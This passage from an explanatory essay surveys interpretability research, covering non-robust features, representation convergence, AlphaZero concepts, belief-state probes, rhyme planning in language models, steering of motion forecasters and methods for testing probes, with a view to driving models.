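CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy. The last row is the most striking because a network that had learned from what people can see in those pictures would call a normal dog a cat and get almost everything wrong. This version also answers an objection to the random version, that faint traces of visible features might have leaked into the alterations and helped a little. Here each class has a fixed wrong label, so the visible features hurt accuracy.

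Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on such patterns, we cannot expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. To get such explanations, engineers would have to build human preferences into the training. Another of their experiments suggests that this can work. They made a training set that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist attacks. An ordinary network trained on this set classified normal images well and also resisted attacks. However, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that removing the non-robust features also reduced accuracy on normal images.

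Later papers differ on whether non-robust features are meaningful to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had argued that they may be more interpretable. Some are small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but are entangled with visible, meaningful ones, while others are artifacts of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes an experiment in which people chose the label they thought a computer was most likely to give an adversarial image, and they did better than chance on most of the images.

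Some adversarial examples are bugs. Ilyas and colleagues mention a set, built by another researcher, that exploited no useful features, and a new network couldn't learn to classify from it. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) likewise separates examples that use non-robust features from those that exploit blind spots in one particular network's weights.

None of this overturns the central result that a network can classify ordinary pictures fairly well using patterns people don't notice. A driving planner trained on camera images could use such patterns too, though these experiments don't show how much its driving would depend on them.

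### Do different models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as models become more capable, their representations become more alike and approach a shared statistical model of reality. This convergence would count against the idea that each network invents its own concepts, since separately trained networks should then have little in common.

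They measured this by taking each picture in a collection, finding its neighbours (the pictures with the most similar activations) in each of two models, and counting how many neighbours the models shared. Some kinds of recoding don't affect this measure. For example, replacing two entries by their sum and difference multiplies every distance by √2, so all the neighbours stay the same.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks shared more neighbours with each other. Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten on average. Chance would give about 0.01 for 1,024 pictures, so the overlap is well above chance but far from complete.

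Huh and colleagues accept that networks with the same outputs can have different internal representations, but they suggest three pressures that reduce the differences. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation. Training also tends to produce simple solutions, and they expect this tendency to be stronger in larger networks.

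They also worked out what the shared representation might be in an idealised world. Certain networks that learn which observations occur together end up with a similarity between a and b, apart from a constant, of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If two things occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is ln 4, or about 1.39, whether the network learned from pictures or text. Colours give some support to this, since the distances between them learned from word patterns resembled those learned from images, and both resembled the way people perceive colours. But the proof assumes that pictures and text carry exactly the same information, which they don't.

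*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some of the apparent convergence between models came from how similarity was measured. Wider networks can look similar by chance, and deeper ones offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. To correct for both, the researchers shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times and measured how much similarity remained. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction lowered the correlation between language ability and a global measure of similarity from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by shared neighbours. Models increasingly agreed on which items were close together, but not on how far apart they were.

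The argument over distances continues. Shi and colleagues showed that the correction can remove a trend when researchers take the best match over all layers. For one group of language models, it changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so they consider global convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that some of the alignment may reflect spurious correlations rather than shared content.

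Even if models converge, they need not converge on human concepts. Two models can agree on which pictures resemble each other without either having a feature that separates pedestrians from everything else. They can also share patterns that people can't see. Adversarial examples made for one network often fool others, and Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the networks having learned similar non-robust features. In their tests, they trained several types of network on pictures that had been altered to fool one network and labelled with its wrong answers. The types that learned most from these pictures were also the easiest to fool with alterations made for that first network.

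Driving models may be less likely to converge than general ones. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that must do well on many tasks, and they give highway lane-following as an example of a narrow task where shortcuts might work better. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have barely studied convergence in models that predict the results of actions.

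### Chess concepts that people learned

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it is a good test of whether a network needs human examples to acquire human concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between the network's representations and the concepts human players use. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a more mixed result for a different chess network. Concepts such as control of the centre could be decoded from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but from deeper layers with only 50 to 65 per cent. The paper describes the deeper layers as drifting towards "alien representations", but accuracy might also drop if the network had finished using those concepts.

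Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, went looking for concepts that people did not have. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that its search had also considered. For each comparison, they looked for the sparsest direction v that scored the preferred line at least as high at every step:

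minimise Σᵢ |vᵢ|, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and worse lines. Another version reversed the inequality to find things AlphaZero's plan avoided.

Most of the directions were not useful, so the researchers filtered them. For each one, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept the direction only if this training improved the model more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. To check for novelty, they tried to rebuild each remaining direction from the activations produced by human games and by AlphaZero's own games. They kept the directions they could rebuild better from AlphaZero's games. This removed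 27.1 per cent of those left after the first filter.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
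|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their performance improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. In one example from the study, most players would press their attack on the black king, but AlphaZero withdrew its queen to regroup on the other side of the board. One grandmaster called an idea in another puzzle useful but "not natural".

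Schut and colleagues present this as a proof of concept. Some puzzles may have been harder than others, and seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. The AI students had a comparison group that trained on random positions, but the grandmasters had no comparison group. Testing similar players who were shown AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would help to separate learning a concept from learning to look for strange moves.

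The study still gives the best evidence that people can learn a concept that was foreign to them. It doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers kept only those that another program could learn from a few examples, and then taught them to some of the best players in the world. The concepts also remained hard to name. Schut and colleagues described the one behind the queen's retreat as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which is too general to help anyone find the move. The grandmasters learned from example positions, with AlphaZero's moves as the answers. To learn a driving model's unstated predictions this way, an engineer would first need to find examples of them.

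## Can a prediction the model never states be recovered?

An unstated prediction is easiest to find when researchers already know what it should be. To ensure this, they can generate the training data from a process simple enough that they can calculate what information a perfect predictor would need at every step.

### Where the right answer is known

A hidden Markov process moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on the current state. Someone who sees only the symbols can't be sure which state the process is in but can work out the probability of each state. This list of probabilities is called the belief state.

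Take a process with two states. State A emits a 1 with chance 0.8 and otherwise a 0, while state B emits a 1 with chance 0.3. After each symbol, the process stays in the same state with chance 0.9. An observer who starts with a belief of 0.5 in A and sees a 1 should update the belief to

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.4 / 0.55 = 0.727

The process may then switch states before the next symbol, which brings the belief in A down to

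0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682

The chance that the next symbol is a 1 has now risen from 0.55 to 0.641. If the observer had seen a 0 instead, the belief in A would have fallen to 0.278. With any number of states, the update is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the list of probabilities, and each entry of the table T⁽ˣ⁾ is the chance of emitting the symbol x while moving from one particular state to another. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, and dividing by this total makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

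In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, only to predict the next symbol in sequences from such processes. They then fitted a linear map from the activations to the belief states. For a process with three hidden states, the possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle, and the map recovered this fractal from the 64 entries of the last layer's activation. It still worked when they fitted it on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state belonged to which input, the fitted map sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

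That result alone doesn't show that the network holds information its output doesn't reveal. In the two-state example, the chance of a 1 is 0.3 + 0.5b, where b is the belief in A, so anyone who knows the network's output can calculate b. A better test needs different beliefs that lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues used a process that emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit is, so the first is useless for predicting the second, but a network that lost it could not predict the third. An observer also has to work out where each group of three begins, and there are 36 belief states in total.

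The network represented these beliefs differently. The distances between its representations closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the differences between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network therefore held information about the future that was not in its current output.

No single layer contained the whole pattern, though, and the researchers recovered it only by combining the activations of all the layers. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They also mention follow-up work that found the same belief patterns in recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time.

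These processes had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. A full belief state for natural language would need more numbers than an activation has, so a language model could hold at most a compressed version. Shai and colleagues also didn't test whether the networks update their beliefs by anything like the formula above.

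### Reading words from the middle of a model

Nobody can calculate the right belief state for ordinary text, so language model researchers started with something simpler, reading words out of the middle layers. Each layer of a transformer adds to a running total, and the model multiplies the final total by a table of weights, W, to get a score for every token. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same step to the total after an earlier layer. If we ignore a rescaling step, the scores after layer k are Whₖ, where hₖ is the running total, or activation, at that layer.

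Middle layers may represent information differently from the last layer, so the tuned lens, from 2023, trains a small linear correction for each layer and calculates W(Aₖhₖ + bₖ). With either lens, researchers can see how the guess for the next token changes from layer to layer. But the next token is an explicit prediction, which the model is about to output anyway. Future Lens, also from 2023, tried to read the tokens after the next one from the activation at a single position, with some success. According to Shai and colleagues, the more distant tokens were easiest to read in the middle layers.

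This look-ahead is short in ordinary text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained linear probes on three large open models to predict later tokens. The probes' accuracy fell with each additional token of distance, and at eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from token frequency.

Even over a few tokens, a successful probe is weak evidence that the model looked ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future outputs, but the model needs only the last number to continue.

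### Stored for later or left over

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two possible explanations for look-ahead. In the first, called pre-caching, the model computes and stores information specifically for later positions, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. In the second, called breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and this also turns out to be useful later. For example, the topic of a paragraph helps predict both the next word and the tenth.

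Ordinary training encourages a transformer to store information that helps it predict later tokens. It can use its activations at all the earlier positions to predict the 20th token, so the error on that token also adjusts the calculations that produced those activations. In what Wu and colleagues call myopic training, the model can still use earlier activations, but the error at each position adjusts only the calculation at that position. If a model trained this way predicts almost as well as one trained ordinarily, storage can't have been contributing much.

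The first test of the method was an artificial task that rewards storing values for later. Each position contains a random number x. The correct output is usually x, but occasionally it is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten positions. The easiest solution is to calculate sin(10x) whenever a new number arrives and keep the result. An ordinary transformer learned to do this even when only 1 per cent of outputs required the sum, although about 90 per cent of the stored values were never used (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for a myopic transformer and 1.26 for always answering zero.

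Storage made much less difference on real text. Wu and colleagues trained models with the same design as the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

| Model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept 94 per cent of the benefit of earlier text ((5.33 − 3.40) / (5.33 − 3.28) = 0.94), so most of what a small language model takes from earlier positions seems to be a by-product. In a second set of models, with up to 2.8 billion weights, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size. But Wu and colleagues started those from models already trained in the ordinary way, so some of the gap could come from switching methods.

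In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with an error of 3.29 after myopic training and 2.53 after ordinary training. Their myopic training was stricter because it also stopped later errors from adjusting the weights that prepare earlier activations for reading. Wu and colleagues allowed those adjustments, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. In the story models, probes read parts of speech equally well after either kind of training, which suggests that storage matters for something more complex than simple grammar.

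Rofin and colleagues add a third explanation. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if a feature is useful at some positions, the network will tend to compute it at others where it has no use. A probe could then find information about the future at a position where it helps predict neither the next token nor later ones.

They also examined Google's Gemma 2 2B. Removing some of its sparse features mainly changed the prediction for the next token, and removing others mainly changed later predictions. Probes that predict several tokens ahead, up to five, relied more on the features that mainly affect the next token. This supports the by-product explanation, because if look-ahead came from storage, the probes should have relied on the features that mainly affect later predictions.

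How much a language model computes about distant tokens, relative to the next few, probably depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on an artificial grammar computed mostly what they needed for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held comparatively more information about distant ones.

If look-ahead is a by-product, then the probe, rather than the model, predicts the future word, using information the model computed for another purpose. Stronger evidence that the model itself makes the prediction would require a task in which a later word affects what the model should write now.

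### A rhyme chosen before the line

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to lead up to its last word. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know whether the model had chosen "rabbit" before starting the line or only on reaching the last word.

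The researchers used a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce what the neurons in a layer contribute instead of the activation itself. It had 30 million features across all layers. They traced which features contributed to "rabbit" and found that some of the important ones were active at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

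To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for both words and raised a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.

The model's implicit prediction of the line's ending also affected words it wrote well before that ending. The "rabbit" features supported features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude changed this part of the line to suit "habit".

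The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. It did so even when the word didn't rhyme. After a first line ending in "gentle light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One injection of "rabbit" produced a line ending in "a timid hare", so that feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

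The 70 per cent figure describes endings that the researchers imposed. When they looked for features representing endings that Claude had chosen itself, they found them in only about half of the poems. Claude may not have planned the other endings, or the transcoder may have failed to capture the plan. The researchers also say the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

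### Which models choose early

Several groups have since looked for planning in open models. Hanna and Ameisen began with planning one word ahead. A model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "a" or "an", and the right choice depends on the next word, "accountant". They tested five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. The two smallest always wrote "a". The largest, with 14 billion weights, got more than 80 per cent of the "an" cases right.

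That model had features for "accountant" that were active before the article and supported other features favouring "an". Setting such features to zero made the models worse at the "an" cases they had been getting right, and multiplying the features by five improved their performance on the cases they had been getting wrong. Neither change had much effect on "a" cases, probably because a model can write the more common article without planning.

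Hanna and Ameisen argue that planning requires a representation that causes both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. In couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

Ma and Rui compared three families of open models. Their probes could read the coming rhyme word at the line break, on average eight tokens early. In the largest model of each family, the probes worked much better there than after the second line had begun. Ma and Rui then replaced the activation at the line break with one from a run on a couplet that had a different rhyme, a technique called patching. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme. At the most effective layer it did so 63 per cent of the time, though with only five pairs of prompts the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48 to 78 per cent.

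Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B changed their rhyme when Ma and Rui patched the last word of the first line, but hardly ever when they patched the line break. These models apparently retrieve information from the first rhyme word when they generate the rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, control of the rhyme moved from that word to the line break at around layer 30. Most of the effect passed through five attention heads, which are transformer components that carry information between positions.

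Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for the same thing in four smaller models and did not find it. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting a word at the line break made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme stayed the same. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "Around" is the injected word and "out" keeps the original rhyme. Jacopin also replaced the whole activation at the line break, in every layer, with the one from a poem that differed only in its rhyme word, a test that doesn't depend on a transcoder finding the right features.

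| Model | Change at the line break | Lines that followed it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Inject a word | 70% end in that word | Lindsey and colleagues |
| Gemma-3-27B | Replace one layer's activation | 63% take the new rhyme | Ma and Rui |
| Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-70B | Replace one layer's activation | Close to none | Ma and Rui |
| Gemma 2 2B | Replace every layer's activation | 11 of 1,260, against 4 with no change | Jacopin |

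Jacopin presents this as a failure to find a plan in small models, not a refutation of the Claude result. A larger model may be needed, but size can't be the whole explanation, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B. The only commercial model in the table dates from October 2024, and current commercial models may well plan more.

*What's the plan?* (2026) is more positive, reporting evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. But according to Ma and Rui, steering in that study worked at the last word of the first line in most models. Steering there may change the sound the model later uses to form the rhyme, rather than an ending it has already selected. When Jacopin repeated the method, one Llama model rhymed half as often and Gemma 2 2B rhymed more often, but the method did not control which word came last.

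The rhyme experiments show that researchers can recover a prediction the model never states, and that the prediction can be as simple as a single word, such as "rabbit". They also show that a model can rhyme well without predicting the rhyme in advance. Llama-3.1-70B doesn't need to choose an ending early if it can look back at the first line at any point. Similarly, a driving model that brakes in time could be responding to each new image as it arrives, without predicting what will happen next.

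### Speed and direction in motion forecasters

The evidence from driving is less direct. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) studied three networks that forecast where road users will go. Each takes a map and one to five seconds of past movement, and outputs six possible paths for each road user. These paths are explicit predictions, so the researchers looked for the information behind them.

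They sorted movement into classes with everyday names and trained linear probes to recover the classes from the activations.

| Property | Classes |
|---|---|
| Speed | High, moderate, low, backwards |
| Acceleration | Accelerating, decelerating, constant |
| Direction | Left, right, straight, stationary |
| Road user | Types such as vehicle and pedestrian |

For a network called RedMotion, the speed probe was right 94.5 per cent of the time on Waymo's dataset and 75.3 per cent on the Argoverse 2 dataset. The direction probe reached about 80 per cent early in training on Waymo's data. The type of road user was the easiest property to recover on both datasets.

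These classes appear to describe movement that the network has already seen, and speed is one of its inputs. The probes therefore recovered the description of the present that the network uses to make its forecast, not a hidden forecast. The probes that Jeon and colleagues trained to find a vehicle's position several seconds ahead come closer to recovering an implicit prediction.

Taş and Wagner then steered the networks along a control vector, the main direction in which the activations for fast and slow road users differed. For changes of up to 50 per cent either way, the forecast speed changed almost in proportion to the steering strength (a correlation of 0.988, or 0.993 after they refined the vector with a sparse autoencoder). In one example, raising the speed also changed the forecast route so that it still fitted the lanes, so the later layers had evidently combined the new speed with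 the map instead of just stretching the old path.

This control can correct a forecaster's predictions when traffic is slower than in its training data. The researchers altered Waymo's recordings so that road users covered about half the distance in the same time. Without steering, RedMotion's best predicted path for each road user was off by 3.27 metres on average. Steering towards lower speeds reduced this error to 1.17 metres. The researchers knew how much correction to apply because they had created the slowdown, but engineers would have to estimate it. Weaker and stronger corrections also reduced the error, to 1.69 and 1.81 metres respectively.

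It is less clear that the vector stands for speed. It was only about 11 degrees from the vector for acceleration, and equally close to the one that separates vehicles from pedestrians. Refining the vectors brought the speed vector even closer to both. Adding "speed" to a pedestrian's activation therefore also makes it more like a vehicle's. This overlap makes sense because vehicles usually move faster, but it means Taş and Wagner have better evidence for the vector's effect than for labeling it "speed".

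Designers can avoid this uncertainty by making the network output an intermediate forecast. *RetroMotion* (2025) describes a model that first forecasts a path for each road user separately, then feeds those paths into a second stage that forecasts interacting road users together. A person can give the model instructions by editing the first set of paths. Because the person is editing paths, nobody has to work out what the edited values represent.

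### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict extremely well without learning what a person would expect it to have learned. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated planets orbiting their suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer on 10 million of these solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999.

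Kepler could predict orbits from their geometry before Newton explained them by a force. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the transformer resembled Kepler or Newton. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses and the relative positions and velocities determine everything about a planet's motion. The researchers call these quantities the state. If the transformer had organised what it learned around the state, it should easily learn any new quantity that depends only on the state.

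In their test, called an inductive bias probe, the researchers train the model a little further on such a quantity and check its answers for cases it hasn't seen. Inputs with the same state should get the same answer, and inputs with different states should usually get different ones. In tests with 100 invented quantities, the orbit model often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

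They also trained it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun:

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. The researchers then trained it on the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they gave another model the true state as input, the same search found the right law every time.

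A simple case shows how a model can predict an orbit without a force. If a planet moves in a circle around a sun at the centre of the map, and θ is the angle it covers in each time step, its positions satisfy

next position = 2 cos θ × current position − previous position

A model could work out 2 cos θ from the first three positions and then continue the orbit indefinitely. Real orbits are ellipses and need a more complicated rule, which can also be geometric.

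The force test was harder for the transformer than for the comparison model, which received the masses as part of the state. A planet's acceleration is the force divided by its own mass, which cancels that mass and leaves GM/r², where M is the mass of the sun. A planet's path therefore contains almost no information about its own mass, and even a model that had learned gravity perfectly could not calculate the force from the positions alone. Also, if no simple formula fits a set of predictions, the search may return a different one each time by chance. But this can't explain all of the errors, since three of the five formulas leave out the distance, which the model could have calculated from the coordinates.

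Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They took models that had learned to predict legal moves and trained them to output the whole board. The models often got the board wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged, so they seemed to have learned little more about the board than they needed to find the next move.

Rofin and colleagues partly disagree. Their linear probes recovered the Othello squares that affected the next legal moves better than the other squares, but still recovered the others better than chance. They traced the representation of these other squares to the storage of information for later moves and the sharing of weights between positions, and detected no contribution from the training signal for the next move. A square that doesn't affect the next move may matter several moves later, so ordinary training favors representing it. By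 contrast, predicting an orbit hardly ever depends on the planet's mass, which is needed to calculate the force.

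## Does the model act on what can be decoded?

The probes that recovered Othello squares with no bearing on the next move raise two doubts that apply to any probe. The probe may have learned the task from its training examples, relying little on what the network had computed. Or the information may be in the activations but have no effect on what the model does. An engineer who sees "cut-in likely" on a display needs to rule out both possibilities before concluding that a cut-in forecast caused the car to brake.

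### Probes that memorise

A powerful enough probe can learn almost any task from activations that identify the input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's success comes from this kind of learning. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on activations from ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

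For comparison, they built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, so "cat" might always be 17 and "ran" always 3. They then trained the same kinds of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels are random, grammar doesn't help predict them, and a probe can do well only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

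| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score about the same on the real task. But the large network could memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech.

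Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to identify from the first layer, which lets a probe recall each word's usual label.

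Researchers could run a similar test on a driving model by randomly labelling each stretch of road in the recordings "cut-in" or "no cut-in" and keeping that label fixed. If a probe learned these labels as easily as real cut-ins, it might only be memorizing which junctions are busy.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. Others consider it a cruder measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, since a word like "love" always gets the same label in them but can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the representation as well as the probe. Selectivity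 is probably most useful for choosing between probes on the same activations, and even a perfectly selective probe can't show that the model uses what the probe finds.

### Information the model does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so that tense could not help the networks tell the three answers apart.

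Probes could still read tense from these networks. For one design, the probe was right 82.8 per cent of the time. Its accuracy was 82.9 per cent when the training data had mixed tenses, and guessing would give 50 per cent. Much of this information came from word representations that other researchers had already trained. When Ravichander and colleagues started that design with random word representations instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61 per cent.

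Driving planners often start from a pretrained vision encoder, as ForeDrive does. A probe might well decode pedestrians from such a planner's activations because the encoder already represented them, even if the planner never learned to respond to them.

### Removing what the probe found

A more direct test is to delete the decoded information and see whether the model's behaviour changes. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this with BERT, a Google language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always choosing the most common label.

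To remove a direction w of length one from an activation h, they subtracted the part of h that lies along it:

h′ = h − (w · h)w

If w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), then w · h = 2.6 and h′ = h − 2.6w = (1.44, −1.08). A probe that reads along w now gets 0.6 × 1.44 − 0.8 × 1.08 = 0, as it would for any other activation edited this way.

Removing any directions might damage a network, so the researchers also removed the same number of random ones for comparison. BERT predicted 94 per cent of words correctly before any removal.

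| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the harm done by removing the property. Removing information about parts of speech did far more harm than random removal. A probe could read phrase starts fairly well, yet removing that information did no harm.

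BERT did so well in this test because it could see the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, as BERT's training does, it got 57.7 per cent right, and removing the information about where phrases start lowered that by 0.8 points. They changed only the last layer before the prediction, and suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by then.

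The removal method was too destructive for some properties. To remove grammatical relations such as subject and object, Elazar and colleagues had deleted 738 directions from activations with 768 entries. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), and accuracy fell to 8.7 per cent. But removing random directions lowered it further, to 4.7 per cent, so the fall isn't evidence that BERT used grammatical relations.

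Two other methods remove only about one direction per class, 41 in this case. Accuracy fell to 79.5 per cent with one and 86.8 per cent with the other, while removing random directions left it at about 94 per cent. Giving BERT the correct labels back and retraining its output step restored accuracy to about 97 per cent. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but much less than the original fall to 7 per cent suggested.

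### Directions that read but do not steer

Researchers can also push a model's activations along the probe's direction instead of removing that direction. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers released copies from different stages of training. The test covered six model sizes at eight stages each, for a total of 48 models. Linear probes could read the target property almost perfectly in all of them, even after only 1,000 training steps. Compared with pushes of the same size in random directions, pushing along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 models, made the answers worse in four, and helped in one.

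The models may still have used the property. A network can hold several copies of the same information, and a probe may put most of its weight on a copy that later layers never use. But Xun's result shows that a direction can be excellent for reading a property and useless for steering. The gap between decoding and steering also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines relations such as which category an item belongs to. Two Llama models did relatively well on both decoding and control, while in Qwen3 14B the directions often decoded the relation reasonably well but had only weak control over the model's words.

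*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) looks for upcoming story events in a model's activations. It tests separately whether probes can decode the events and whether steering changes which events the model writes, because information about the future can be a by-product of predicting the next word.

The table lists what a researcher can conclude from each kind of result.

| Result | Reasonable conclusion | Still possible |
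|---|---|---|
| A probe succeeds | The activations and the probe together are enough to recover the property | The probe memorised the task |
| A selective probe succeeds | The activations hold the property in an accessible form | The model ignores it |
| Removal harms the output more than random removal does | Later layers use the property or something mixed up with it | The mixed-up information did the work |
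| Removal changes nothing | Later layers don't need this copy | Earlier layers used it, or another copy remains |
| Adding the direction changes the output as expected | The model responds to that direction | It seldom does so at natural strengths, or the name is wrong |
| Adding the direction changes nothing | This direction doesn't control the output | The model uses the property through another direction |

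### Driving with blank cameras

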